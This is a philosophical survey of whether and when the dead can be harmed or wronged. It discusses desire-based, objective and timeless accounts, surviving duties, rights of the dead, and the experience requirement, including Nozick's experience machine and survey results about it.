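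In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman asks whether a good life is "just a string of good years". It would be if well-being were additive, so that the value of a period was the sum of how well off the person was at each moment in it. The sums for Zed assumed something like this. Velleman rejects the assumption, but by the value of a period he still means its value for the person whose life it is. So when he says that a later event can lower the value of a life, he means that it can make the life less good for that person.

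At forty, the campaigner works late one evening on a plan for new flood defences. On the desire-based account, a flood that destroys Venice after her death makes her worse off that evening, because she then has a desire that the flood will frustrate. Velleman can deny this and say that the evening was as good for her as it would have been if Venice had survived, but that her life as a whole was worse because her fifty years of effort, including that evening's work, were wasted.

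The two approaches also differ over which events matter. The desire-based account can cover Zed's burial, since he wanted to be cremated. But the burial would hardly change the value of his accomplishments or the meaning of anything he did. Grover's proposal could apply to a chemist who never cared whether her work would last. If someone uses her discovery to make a poison after her death, that might change the value of what she accomplished, although it frustrates no desire of hers. Someone who thinks well-being depends on what people want may say that her achievement turned out worse but her life did not go worse for her.

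## Views on which the harm falls after death or at no time

The obvious date for the harm to Zed is Friday, when his relatives bury him. Defenders of the antemortem view reject that date because Zed no longer exists by then. Philosophers who want to keep the Friday date have either looked for something that outlasts Zed and could suffer the harm, or argued that a person can be harmed on a day when he does not exist.

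### Something that outlasts the person

On Feinberg's early view, Zed's interests outlast him. In 1977 he wrote that "the true subjects of harms are interests", so the burial on Friday harmed something that still existed, Zed's interest in cremation. He withdrew this view in 1984 because it treated each interest as if it were "a little person in its own right". He was right to withdraw it. A debt can also outlast the creditor, but failing to pay it isn't bad for the debt. When we say that someone damaged a woman's interests, we normally mean that she was made worse off, not that the interests were.

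Daniel Sperling, writing in 2008, was less worried about adding to the list of things that exist. He thought an event harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they were before, so he needed a subject with a position both before and after death. He called this the Human Subject and wrote that it "always exists", though not "in a physical or material way". If Zed is his Human Subject, he did not stop existing when he died, and Sperling must explain how he can exist immaterially. If Zed and the Human Subject are different, the burial may have harmed the Human Subject, but it isn't clear why that would be bad for Zed. Heathwood raises much the same problem, and also doubts that something with no consciousness can fare well or badly at all.

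Raymond Belliotti holds that Zed's life in the biographical sense lasts longer than Zed does, since a biography of him could reasonably include his burial. Belliotti thinks later events can lower the value of this life, but he denies that they thereby harm Zed, who is no longer there. Velleman, by contrast, was discussing a life's value for the person whose life it is. Belliotti's position is coherent, but it is a version of the no-harm view, with an added explanation of why so many people feel that something has gone wrong.

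In *Permanent Value*, Christopher Frugé tries to show that Zed himself still exists after death. He wants people's lives to have value for them forever, which requires a subject that never stops existing. This rules out corpses, which decay, and the social practices that Patrick Stokes thinks can sustain a dead person. Frugé also rejects stand-ins, because "the replacement person is not the person". He tentatively suggests that people are concrete while alive and abstract after death. The dead Zed would be the same individual as the living one but would have no thoughts or feelings.

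Frugé uses a story to argue that things can be good or bad for people after they die. Anima has devoted a lifetime to saving species from extinction. A machine called the Recombiner scatters Anima's atoms and is due to put them back together a thousand years later. While Anima is scattered, people wipe out several species to thwart Anima. Frugé thinks these extinctions harm Anima when they happen, since similar extinctions would harm Anima if they happened before the scattering or after the return. He then supposes that the machine breaks and Anima never comes back. If that makes no difference to whether the extinctions were harmful, then people who die in the ordinary way can also be harmed after death.

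Someone who accepts the existence requirement can reject the first step of this argument. Perhaps the extinctions harm Anima only on returning, when the species Anima cared about are gone. If the machine breaks, Anima never returns, so there is no time at which the harm could occur. This seems natural for a person who comes home to bad news after a thousand years away, but less natural if Anima never hears the news.

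Frugé later raised two doubts about the abstract person. It is hard to see how anyone could stay the same individual while changing from a concrete thing into an abstract one, and it is hard to see how an abstract object could fare well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about corpses. A sleeping woman who feels nothing may have a well-being level of zero, because she could be doing better or worse. A bag of concrete has no level at all, and neither, it seems, does a corpse. An abstract Zed also seems more likely to have no level than a level of zero.

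A biography is not the person it is about, though it is easy to believe that biographies outlast people. Frugé's abstract Zed would be the right person if he existed, but we have little reason to believe in him apart from his usefulness to this argument.

### Harm without a subject

In 2010, Harriet Baber defended a postmortem view that gives up the existence requirement. On her view, the burial harmed Zed on Friday although neither he nor any substitute for him existed then. Frugé has since moved towards this position, proposing in *Value after death* (2022) that well-being is a kind of artifact, which people create through what they value and which can outlast them as other artifacts do.

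His example is a composer, Composa, who writes a rule for turning temperature records from various cities over the next five hundred years into notes. Composa then dies. The piece seems to be completed over those five centuries, and its aesthetic qualities seem to change as notes are added. If a composition can improve after the composer is gone, perhaps Zed's well-being can rise or fall after Zed is gone.

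Frugé calls such cases suggestive rather than decisive, and they differ from Zed's in an important way. We can call a quartet beautiful without considering how its composer is doing, but Zed's well-being just is how things are going for Zed. Saying that it fell on Friday seems to amount to saying that Zed was doing worse on Friday.

Some things can still be true of the dead. Socrates is famous now, although he no longer exists. But fame consists in what living people think and say. Anyone who defends subjectless harm must hold that being badly off is more like being famous than like being in pain. A desire theorist may find this easier to accept than a hedonist would, since whether a desire is frustrated depends partly on what happens elsewhere.

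Frugé's case for harm after death also relies on an example about timing. Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur, is on holiday on a remote island that news takes days to reach, and is enjoying the scuba diving too much to think about work. On Friday Aggie's water systems lose their funding, and over the weekend the contracts for Aggie's farm buildings fall through. On Sunday a shark kills Aggie, who has heard about none of this. On Monday regulators ban Aggie's genetically modified tomato and then a series of other products, which completes the collapse of the business. Frugé finds it arbitrary to say that the harm stopped on Sunday, or that Monday's bans harmed Aggie before they happened.

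The example is awkward for anyone who thinks that the living are harmed when the harmful event occurs but the dead are harmed at some earlier time. Luper avoids this problem because he accepts the earlier time in both cases. On his view, Friday's losses and Monday's bans all harmed Aggie while Aggie had the ambitions they defeated. People who accept the existence requirement will say that the difference between Sunday and Monday isn't arbitrary, since Aggie no longer existed on Monday.

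Frugé also makes an argument about death itself. In his example, Dethora dies of cancer at eighty with 90 units of lifetime well-being. If she had been cured, she would have lived to a hundred and reached 130. Frugé argues that if the dead keep none of the value of their lives, then after the time she would have died anyway, both lives are worth nothing to her and her early death is no longer bad for her. He compares the two lives to cups that held different amounts of water, all of which has now evaporated.

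But a lifetime total may be more like a rainfall record. If 90 millimetres fell one July and 130 the next, the first July was drier, and this is still true long after the water has evaporated. Frugé replies to this kind of point that a truth about how much value Dethora once had does not show that anything is valuable for her now. That is correct, but someone who thinks death harms us can accept it, because they need to claim only that Dethora had the worse of two possible lives, not that she still has it.

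### Dating a frustrated desire

Baber's view is a special case of a more general one, that an unfulfilled desire is bad for a person at the time when what they wanted fails to happen. Zed wanted his relatives to cremate him, and they failed to do so on Friday, so on this view he was worse off on Friday.

Heathwood tests this answer with a desire about the past. Fabienne has recently become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers. She learns that they played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won, but they lost. If the harm occurs when the desired event fails to occur, the defeat was bad for Fabienne in 2018, when she had no interest in baseball. The result is stranger if she takes an interest in a series the team lost before she was born, because she would then have been badly off, in this small respect, before she existed. Frederick Choo notes in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*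 that Baber accepts that people can benefit at times when they do not exist.

Frugé's version does better here. In *Permanent Value* he proposed that something has value for people at a time only if it furthers or frustrates a concern that they have formed by then and have not abandoned. Fabienne had formed no such concern in 2018, so the defeat was not bad for her then. Zed had formed his wish by Friday, and Frugé doesn't count dying as abandoning a wish. So someone who dates the harm to Zed to Friday can also accept the common-sense verdict about Fabienne, but they must still believe that a person can be harmed on a day when that person no longer exists.

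Eden Lin argues for similar dates from the more general principle that nobody receives a benefit until all the conditions for receiving it have been met. A lecturer whose university will approve her tenure next month does not have tenure today, even if the approval is certain. For desires, the conditions are that the person has wanted something and that it has happened, so the benefit comes at the later of the two times. This puts Fabienne's disappointment at the time she forms the desire, and it would put Zed's harm on Friday. Lin also offers a version that includes the existence requirement and so rules out posthumous harm. *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* objects to Lin's view on other grounds, arguing that it gives implausible answers about how much a fulfilled desire benefits someone.

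Duncan Purves, in *Desire satisfaction, death, and time* (2017), thinks that some benefits and harms occur only at a "fusion" of separate moments, just as a class that meets on Mondays and Fridays takes place at a time made up of both days. On this view, the burial would harm Zed at a time made up of the Sunday on which he wanted cremation and the Friday on which he didn't get it, but not on either day alone. Purves gives the same answer to the question of when death is bad for the person who dies.

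The analogy with the class seems to count against his view. As Choo points out, the class occurs on both days because part of it happens on Monday and part on Friday. If harm were like this, part of Zed's harm would fall on Friday, when he does not exist. If no part of the harm falls on either day, the example of the class does not help explain how it can fall on the two together. Heathwood also finds the view in tension with the existence requirement, since Zed does not exist throughout the combined time.

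Choo's own view shows how hard it is to find any date for the harm. He accepts Lin's principle about conditions and combines it with Dale Dorsey's principle that nothing can benefit people at a time when they lack the relevant desire. Both principles have some appeal, but no day satisfies both, because on Sunday Zed has the desire but the burial hasn't happened, and by Friday he has no desires. Choo concludes that people never benefit when a desire they have already lost is fulfilled. This implies that the burial did not harm Zed by frustrating his wish.

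Choo's main example concerns a living man, so it doesn't depend on doubts about whether the dead exist. At twenty-one, Gary longs to live in Japan. He then loses interest, and at thirty his employer posts him there. The posting doesn't seem to benefit him by giving him what he used to want. Choo admits that not everyone shares his reactions to such cases. Unlike Zed, Gary changed his mind, so a defender of posthumous harm can agree about Gary and still insist that the burial was bad for Zed. But such a defender cannot keep both principles and also hold that the harm occurs at a particular time.

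### Harms that do not depend on caring

Objective accounts do not face the problem of assigning a time to a desire, because on these accounts some things are bad for people whether or not they want to avoid them. Kant's remark about slander may express such a view, since he did not say that slander would injure him only if he minded. Paul Griseri defended an objective account in 1987. Levenbook's example is degradation, which she thinks a woman can suffer in a coma or through the abuse of her dead body.

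In the abstract of *Welfare and Harm After Death*, Levenbook says that her case is incomplete because it establishes only what many people regard as a necessary condition for harm. Her argument would remove one obstacle to accepting posthumous harm, but she deliberately avoids the question of when the harm occurs.

Critics often object that objective accounts allow something to be good or bad for people who would be completely unmoved by it. The American philosopher Peter Railton called this "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Suppose an anatomist sincerely tells her students that they may use her skeleton for practical jokes after she dies, and she would have laughed at the results. If degradation is bad for people regardless of their attitudes, and the jokes are degrading, then her students make her life go worse even though she was happy for them to play the jokes.

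Levenbook could reply that people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them, and that someone who cheerfully puts up with contempt is still badly treated. Railton's condition also allows for mistakes, since it refers to what people would find attractive or compelling if they were rational and aware. So the objection works only for an anatomist who would remain unmoved after thinking the matter through. Probably few people are like that. For everyone else, a theory based on informed desires could support the same conclusion as an objective theory, so we would have less need of the objective one.

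Objective accounts also make the harm harder to date. If a colleague mocks a living man behind his back, and this is bad for him in itself, it is natural to say that it is bad for him while the colleague is doing it. Saying the same about a dead man conflicts with the existence requirement. The antemortem view relies on the time of the desire, so it gives no date if he never cared about mockery. Choosing a single year of his life would be arbitrary, and spreading the harm over his whole life implies that the mockery was already bad for him on his wedding day, decades before it happened and without his having any wish about it.

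### Harm at no particular time

If no date for the harm is satisfactory, perhaps the harm has no date. Nagel suggested in his 1970 paper on death that people have definite locations in space and time, but that the good and bad things that befall them need not. Some writers have taken him to mean only that the time is vague. William Grey compares the time of the harm to when a man starts to go bald, which has no sharp boundaries. But even a vague period must come before, at or after death, so this reading does not avoid the choice between the antemortem and postmortem views.

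Jens Johansson gave the name "atemporalism" to the stricter view that death is bad for the person who dies "but not at any time". He has defended it against an objection, but has also argued that if the badness of death must have a time, that time is a fusion of the kind Purves describes. Both arguments are about death itself, not events after it.

Death could be bad for someone without being bad at any particular time. Zed's actual total of 600 units is smaller than the 660 he would have had by living longer, and there is no point in asking when it is smaller.

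We can make the same sort of comparison for the burial, between 595 units and 605. But here the lower total is supposed to include something bad that the higher one lacks, a frustrated desire. We can't tell when that bad thing occurred from the fact that one total is timelessly lower than the other. Defending a timeless view of posthumous harm therefore requires a stronger claim than defending a timeless view of death. The claim is that something can be bad for Zed in itself, and count towards how his life went, without being bad for him on any day of his life.

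On the most general version of the timeless view, nothing is good or bad for people at any particular time. That cannot be right, because a headache is bad for people while they have it. Choo adds that we ask friends how their week was, and that social scientists track how well people are doing over time. These practices would make little sense if people were not better or worse off at particular times.

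On a narrower version, headaches have dates, and only objective harms that nobody feels, such as secret ridicule, are timeless. Heathwood points out that this is still too broad, since secret ridicule of a living man seems to be bad for him when it happens. On the narrowest version, objective, unfelt harms are timeless only when they come from events after the victim's death. Heathwood calls this coherent but "dubiously ad hoc". It gives the right answer about living people, but it exempts the dead from the rule that harms have dates, apparently only because the rule causes trouble in their case.

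The narrowest version is still the most defensible, and it seems less ad hoc if we derive it from a rule that applies to everyone. Suppose that a harm occurs at the first time when all its conditions have been met and the victim exists, and that if there is no such time, the harm has no date. On this rule, a headache has a date, and so does secret ridicule of a living person. A slander that begins after its victim's death has no date, because she no longer exists by the time it happens. The rule does not mention death, and it does not require that the victim survive death or that she be harmed at a time when she does not exist.

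The timeless view does not show that the slander harmed her. Someone who accepts the same rule about dates can instead accept Lin's stricter version, on which a harm with no date is not a harm. We can use the timeless view to answer the question of when the slander was bad for her only if we already have good reason to think that it was.

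## Reasons to respect the dead that do not depend on harm

Someone might think that slander harms a dead woman because we already believe that we ought not to slander her. Feinberg argued in this way in 1974 and again in 1984. Heathwood sets out the argument as follows:

1. There are possible acts that we have reason not to do because they would harm a dead person.
2. If so, posthumous harm is possible.
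3. So posthumous harm is possible.

The second step is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the first. That step claims both that we have reason not to treat the dead in certain ways and that this reason is based on harm. Most people will accept that we have some reason to cremate Zed, and many would say that his relatives wronged him by burying him. Levenbook notes that people generally accept the idea of wronging the dead more readily than the idea of harming them. Harming people is the most familiar way of wronging them, so harm is a natural explanation of these wrongs, but the argument succeeds only if it is also the best explanation.

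### Explanations that leave harm out

Heathwood lists several other reasons. Burying Zed might break a promise to him, violate his rights, or interfere with his property without his consent. His relatives might also be acting on a policy that they could not will everyone to follow, which is one of Kant's tests for wrong action. We can add the effects on the living and the impersonal value of some things that dead people made or cared for.

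Impersonal value applies when the dead have left something worth keeping. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes an obligation not to wilfully destroy highly valuable goods that our predecessors left to us and later generations. Future people would benefit, but we would owe the obligation to present and past people. It would give us a reason to preserve Venice and to refuse Virgil's request to burn the *Aeneid*, but no reason to cremate Zed.

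Ignoring a will often wrongs someone living. A solicitor who keeps the money a widow left to her niece cheats the niece, whether or not he also harms the widow. But if the widow asked her executors to burn her letters and they sell them instead, they deprive no heir of anything. The natural objection to the sale is that the letters were hers, and that owning them included the right to decide what would happen to them after she died. Someone who denies that the dead can be harmed can accept this, but still has to explain why her decision should bind anyone after her death.

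Organ removal raises the same difficulty. Suppose a man has refused to be a donor, and a surgeon secretly takes tissue from his body during an authorised post-mortem. The surgeon promised him nothing, and his family will never know. The obvious explanation of why this is wrong is that the man had a right to refuse. Similarly, if a patient has refused to give blood for research and a doctor takes a little extra while he is unconscious, the doctor wrongs him even if he is no worse off. Ignoring the refusal seems wrong whether or not it was also bad for the patient, as a desire theorist might insist. The dead man's case differs because he no longer exists to hold the right.

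Slander is harder to explain without mentioning the victim. In *Speaking of the Dead*, Scarre discusses the composer Antonio Salieri, whom Peter Shaffer's play *Amadeus* presents, without any basis in fact, as Mozart's jealous murderer. Nobody alive remembers Salieri, so the play causes no grief to a widow or friend. We might still object to it for the sake of truth, which is part of the Richard III Society's case for restoring that king's reputation. But truth is also at stake when a historian misdates a battle, so it doesn't explain why slander seems to wrong its victim.

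Respecting dead people's reputations might also reassure the living, who do not want to be slandered when they are gone. Scarre accepts that this is a reason to be careful about how we speak of the dead, but doubts that it applies very widely. Most people care what their friends and families will think of them, but few worry about what strangers will think in two hundred years.

Kant thought that slander wrongs the dead, though he admitted that he could not show how this was possible. He still allowed well-founded accusations against them. Scarre develops the idea by imagining a scientist, Professor Jones, who does not care what anyone will think of him after his death. On the antemortem view, a later slander frustrates no interest of his and so does not harm him. Scarre thinks it may still wrong him, because telling a damaging lie about a moral agent fails to respect his status, whether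 or not he minds. If so, the argument from reasons to harm fails in this case. However, Scarre suggests in a note that everyone may have an interest, conscious or not, in having that status respected. The slander would then harm Jones, but only because he would have an interest in something he does not care about.

### Partridge's social contract

Partridge denied that the dead have interests, but he did not think we could do as we liked with their wills and reputations. His defence of respect for the dead begins with the living, who can imagine the world without themselves and who care about particular people, places and causes for their own sake. They therefore want to make arrangements for after their deaths, and must trust others to carry them out.

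Partridge's example is Alfred Nobel, who left his fortune to establish prizes. Suppose Nobel's family had overturned the will and spent the money on hospitals and orphanages. Partridge did not think this would have harmed Nobel. But if people regularly set wills aside because the dead are beyond harm, nobody could rely on a will, and few would make one. Living people would lose the satisfaction of providing for what they care about. Each generation therefore has a reason to respect the wishes of the dead, because doing so maintains the practice that protects its own wishes.

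Respecting the dead to protect our own plans may sound too self-interested. A woman who keeps a promise to her dead father is usually thinking of him, not of the security of her own will. Partridge agreed, and even doubted that acting only to protect one's own plans would count as conscientious. He distinguished a good person's motives from the justification for having them. Someone choosing rules for a society would want its members to feel loyalty to the dead, even though the reason for encouraging that loyalty is its benefit to the living.

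This account is a persuasive defence of public institutions. Wills, burial instructions and organ donor registers all depend on people's confidence that others will respect them. The account also explains why someone who thinks the dead cannot be harmed can sensibly make a will, because people can care while alive about what happens after they die, as Nobel cared about science and peace. But it is less convincing when nobody will ever discover that the dead person's wishes were ignored.

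Lukas Meyer, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, describes a case of this kind, in which a man he also calls Alfred Nobel wants to found a science prize but has told nobody and left it out of his will. The man has an accident while hiking in remote mountains with his friend Barbara, and both realise that he will die before help comes. He asks her to promise that his fortune will go to the prize.

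If Barbara gives her word and then does nothing, nobody else will lose confidence in promises or wills. Partridge could reply that dying people need others to keep promises even when no one is checking, so a sensible rule would make no exception for secrecy. That shows why we should want Barbara to be reliable, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to keep this promise if she can break it without weakening the practice. Kant's test does better, because she could not will that everyone break secret deathbed promises whenever it suited them. If everyone did, nobody would believe such promises. But most people would add that Barbara would be letting Nobel down, and neither explanation includes that.

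### Duties that outlive a right

Meyer tries to preserve this connection with Nobel without attributing interests or rights to the dead. In the mountains, Nobel acquired a right that Barbara keep her promise after his death. The right ended when he died, because there was no longer anyone to hold it, but the reasons for it remained. It is still true that Barbara gave him her word, and people still have reason to protect trust in promises, especially promises to the dying, who will never be able to check whether they are kept. These reasons still bind Barbara, who is alive, so her duty continues after his right has ended. Meyer calls this a surviving duty.

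She has the duty partly because Nobel had a right against her, so it isn't simply a duty to her contemporaries. Other people may still criticise or penalise her for breaching it, because the general reasons for keeping promises are their concern too.

Meyer considers a variation in which John forges Nobel's will and Barbara later exposes John. Nobel is at first a man whose wishes John has thwarted, and later a man whose wishes people have carried out. These are only Cambridge changes in Nobel, meaning that something new becomes true of him without any real change in him. They can therefore happen after he has ceased to exist, odd as that may seem. Following David-Hillel Ruben, Meyer locates the real changes in John, who breaches a duty and may feel guilty, and in the people who condemn him.

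Meyer concludes that we can neither harm nor wrong the dead, because either would require a real change in them. This condition seems too strict. If a man spreads lies in a distant town about a living woman, and they never reach or affect her, she undergoes no real change, yet he surely wrongs her. Meyer could drop the condition and say only that a wrong requires an existing victim, while a duty requires only an existing person to bear it. That is consistent, but it means that Barbara can break her promise to Nobel without wronging him.

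Surviving duties can also cover people who left no instructions. Meyer assumes that people generally want the reputation they deserve, even after death. Victims of a historical crime deserve to have others publicly recognise them as victims and those responsible as wrongdoers. If we have a duty to restore that reputation, we can fulfil it with a monument, a speech or a day of remembrance. Meyer calls this symbolic compensation because it expresses a willingness to compensate the victims but cannot make their lives better. The same duty would give us a reason to correct the story about Salieri.

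### Whether the dead can have rights

Meyer's account would be unnecessary if the dead kept their rights. Whether the dead can have rights depends on what a right is. According to the Will Theory, people have a right only if they have some control over the corresponding duty, such as the power to waive it. Dead people cannot waive anything, so it is hard to count them as right-holders under this theory, as it is with very young children. According to the Interest Theory, rights protect interests, so the dead can have rights if they have interests of the relevant kind.

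Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, defends rights for the dead but rejects the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer's argument for them. Kramer proposed including the aftermath of a person's life in the overall course of that person's existence. According to him, the dead can hold rights for as long as they remain present in other people's lives through their continuing influence on events, others' memories of them, and the possessions they leave to others.

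Bowen objects that this makes rights depend on fame. Shakespeare would keep his rights far longer than an obscure contemporary, and a notorious tyrant would keep his longer than most decent people. Someone who died without friends or family might have none. Bowen adds that many things matter to the living without having rights. The Whanganui River in New Zealand is a spiritual entity for Māori people, but he does not think its importance to them is enough to make it a right-holder.

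Another objection is that a duty can serve someone's interests without being justified by them. On Kramer's version of the Interest Theory, a duty can correspond to a person's right if it protects that person's interests, even if it exists for some other reason. Bowen imagines kidnappers who will kill all their captives unless each one who is able does some hard labour. The captives owe it to one another to work, and their work also benefits the kidnappers. Bowen argues that if Kramer's account applied to moral rights, the kidnappers would have a right to the work, which is absurd. He concludes that people have a moral right only if their own interests help to justify the corresponding duty. Our memories of the dead may justify duties concerning them, but those duties would be based on the interests of the people who remember.

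Bowen therefore looks for interests that belong to the dead themselves. Like Parfit, he argues that anyone who accepts that the living can be harmed without feeling it has no good reason to deny that the dead can be too. The political philosopher Cécile Fabre disagrees. She argues that if Jill secretly betrays Jack while he is alive, she harms him because his experience of his life no longer matches the facts. After his death, he has no experience that her betrayal could make false. Bowen replies that if Jack found out, he would mind losing a real friendship as well as having been wrong about it.

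On Bowen's account, the dead have rights only because events after death can be good or bad for them. If he is right, rights cannot explain our reasons to respect the dead in the way Heathwood's list suggested, without appeal to posthumous harm. So those who deny posthumous harm cannot use Bowen's argument to show that Zed's relatives violated his rights. They could say that Zed had a right while he was alive, like the one Meyer gives to Nobel, but then they have to explain how anyone can violate it once he is dead.

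Bowen also points out that duties concerning the dead need not be duties to them. We might owe it to Zed's sister to cremate him, or we might have a duty to cremate him that we owe to nobody. In either case, burying him would be wrong but would not wrong him, and it would not be fitting for his friends to resent the burial on his behalf.

### Whether a wrong needs a victim

Those who deny posthumous harm because the person no longer exists may have to deny posthumous wrongs too. Heathwood points out that anyone who accepts the existence requirement for harm might also accept one for violations of rights. Ott draws this conclusion. He links our duties to one another with our ability to harm or benefit one another, and he does not accept that a corpse can be a victim.

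Heathwood observes that people who find posthumous harm incredible can turn Feinberg's argument around. If only harm could explain our reasons for respecting the dead, they could conclude that we have no such reasons. But they need not go that far if they accept Partridge's account of why the living benefit from honouring wills and promises. They would still have to give up the thought that Barbara would be wronging Nobel, and many people are more confident of that than of any theory about when a person must exist.

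Someone who wants to keep this thought but deny that the dead can be harmed needs to say whom Barbara would wrong. The obvious candidate is Pitcher's antemortem person, Nobel as he was in the mountains when he asked for her promise. But if the living Nobel can be wronged by what Barbara does after his death, we can no longer reject posthumous harm merely because nobody is left to suffer it. This is awkward for Partridge, who wanted to deny harm to the dead on that ground and still say that we can wrong them.

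A hedonist can consistently say that Barbara wrongs the living Nobel by breaking her word to him but does not harm him, because nothing she does after his death affects how his life felt. Accepting that we can wrong the dead identifies a victim and so weakens the argument from the missing person, but it does not show that later events can make a life worse.

### What only harm could justify

A government that accepted the no-harm view could still enforce wills, require consent for organ removal and put up memorials to the victims of past crimes. It could not claim that a memorial compensates those victims by benefiting them. It also could not punish a dead man by making his life worse for him, as the Church apparently hoped to do when it burned Wyclif's remains. It could honour a dead scientist out of gratitude, but the honour would not benefit her.

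The difference matters most when a dead person's wish has no promise, property right or public practice to support it. Suppose a poet comes to hate her early work and hopes nobody will reprint it, because she wants people to judge her by the poems she spent thirty years learning to write. She records this wish only in her diary. Long after the copyright has expired, a publisher finds the diary in an archive. He has promised her nothing, and he could ignore her wish without weakening anyone's trust in wills. The quality of the early poems gives him no reason to save or suppress them.

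If the publisher had promised the poet on her deathbed not to reprint her poems, he would have a much stronger reason not to do so, although reprinting them would frustrate the same wish. This suggests that in ordinary deathbed cases the reason comes mostly from the promise, not from harm. A believer in posthumous harm can agree, and say that a weaker reason remains without the promise. Some people will think that the publisher then has no reason to consider what she wanted, while others will think that he should at least hesitate for her sake. His hesitation might express respect for her as a writer, which need not involve harm. But if he hesitates because reprinting the poems would undo some of what she spent thirty years trying to achieve, he seems to be treating the reprinting as bad for her.

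## Whether a harm must be felt

The dead poet will never know that the publisher has reprinted her early work. If the reprinting is bad for her all the same, people can suffer harm without feeling it. Many philosophers argue from harms that living people never feel to harm after death. Heathwood, who considers this the most important argument for posthumous harm, gives it two premises:

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it has no effect on that person's experience.
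2. If that is possible, an event after someone's death can be bad for that person too.

When Aristotle reported the popular belief about the dead, he compared them with living people who do not know what is happening to them. Heathwood finds a hint of the argument in this comparison. It will persuade only those who already think that dishonour is bad for a living man even if he does not know of it. Parfit's argument from the exile to the dead parent has the same form.

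The first premise is that the experience requirement is false. Under this requirement, an event can be good or bad for people only if it affects their experience. An event counts as affecting someone's experience if the experience would have been different without it, so even a painless death can meet the requirement. The requirement has some appeal. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan asked in 1992 how something could really benefit a person "if it never 'touches' her".

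### The betrayed man, the businessman and the machine

Nagel imagined a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, and whose acquaintances despise him but treat him politely. If what he doesn't know can't hurt him, none of this is a misfortune for him unless he suffers as a result. Nagel thought this got the explanation backwards, since discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. A hedonist could reply that we can be unhappy about things that don't affect our own well-being, as Parfit would have been if he had heard that the sick stranger had died.

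Nagel followed the case of the betrayed man with two cases about the dead. If a harm must be felt, he wrote, a man is not injured if his executor ignores his wishes, or if everyone comes to believe that a dead author's books were all written by his brother, who died in Mexico at twenty-eight.

Kagan developed the case of the betrayed man into that of the deceived businessman. In *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, Weijers (2017) discusses a version in which two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, successful firms and the respect of their communities. The first was right. The second man's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner was stealing from the firm, which would soon be bankrupt. The two lives felt exactly the same, so if the first man's life was better for him, the experience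 requirement is false.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is the most famous of these cases. While you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, the machine makes you think and feel that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, you would plug in for life and forget that you had. Many people say they would refuse, and that they would be better off in a real life that felt the same.

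The experience machine may also be a problem for the usual explanation of posthumous harm, which appeals to desires. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the common assumption that only hedonists need to worry about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that some people do want to plug in, and that a simple desire theory implies they would be better off if they did. Anyone who thinks that even these people would be missing something needs an objective theory, and it is harder to explain on an objective theory when a dead person is harmed.

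### Discovery, wrongdoing and the shield

Wayne Sumner, Ben Bramble and James Stacey Taylor all accept the experience requirement despite such cases. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) counts Sumner among several philosophers who think that biases and irrelevant factors distort our judgments about the machine. Bramble argues that a hedonist might refuse to plug in because a computer could not supply the full pleasures of love and friendship. This is not a very good reply, since Nozick stipulated that the machine could supply them.

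Weijers makes a more careful case against relying on the example of the deceived businessman. So much deception would normally show, if only in less tender hugs, so readers may not believe that the two lives felt the same. The betrayals we know about are the ones that came to light, usually with bad results, and our gut reactions reflect that. Unlike the businessman, we also know about the deception, and we cannot easily set that knowledge aside. Finally, the deceivers are selfish and treat him badly, so we may be mistaking the wrong they do him for a harm.

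Weijers also objects to asking which life people would choose. The honest life has everything good in the deceived one, plus honesty, so anyone who gives even a small chance to the view that deception is bad in itself should choose the honest life to be safe. This is a fair objection to treating the choice as evidence, but it doesn't explain why people pity the businessman. Someone nearly certain that he had lost nothing would have little reason to feel sorry for him.

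To make people choose between honesty and happiness, Weijers describes Jenny, an atheist who loves discussing atheism with her husband, Fred. Fred secretly becomes religious and hides it perfectly until they die together in a balloon accident. His new faith makes him a more attentive husband, so Jenny is happier than if he had never converted. Weijers expects many readers to think that the deceived Jenny has the better life. Even if they do, this doesn't show that the deception did her no harm, because they may think only that her extra happiness outweighs a kindly meant deception.

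A simpler case involves no wrongdoing. Nagel mentions a man who wastes his life cheerfully looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants. Nobody deceives or mistreats him. Suppose he would have been no happier doing anything else. Anyone who still thinks that things went badly for him cannot be confusing harm with wrongdoing, though a hedonist will deny that things went badly, because he was happy.

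The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replies to people who give up the experience requirement but still hold that a person must be able to experience a harm. The betrayed man meets this weaker condition, because he could have walked in on his friends while they were mocking him, but the dead cannot meet it. In the podcast episode *Must harms be experienced to be harmful?*, Jernberg explains how Fischer adds a guardian to the story who would block any evidence of the betrayal before it reached the man. No evidence ever comes his way, so the guardian never has to act, and everything that actually happens to the man is the same as before. If the betrayal was bad for him without the guardian, an idle guardian can hardly make it harmless, even though the man can no longer find out about it.

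Jernberg adds that the guardian must be infallible, or some small chance of discovery would remain. He also considers the reply that the guardian may make the betrayal harmless, just as firing a gun into the air would endanger nobody if the bullets were certain to evaporate. Fischer answers that the cases differ, because the gossip damages the man's reputation whether or not he could ever hear of it. But his opponents deny that a bad reputation is bad for someone who cannot feel its effects. The guardian example shows that people who think the betrayal harmed the man cannot explain the harm by the chance that he would find out, but not that they are right to think he was harmed. Readers may still react to the story as they would to an ordinary betrayal.

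### Surveys about the experience machine

Several researchers have asked ordinary people about Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, and gave each student one of seven scenarios to read. Of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version in a 2018 study, and 71 percent of their participants preferred reality.

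These majorities shrink or disappear when the story changes. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave it. When their real life would be bad, only 3 of 24 wanted to leave. The sample was very small, and those who stayed may just have disliked the alternative. But in a neutral version, which emphasised how different reality would be from the life they knew, 59 percent preferred to stay. Perhaps people who refuse Nozick's machine are partly expressing attachment to the life they already have.

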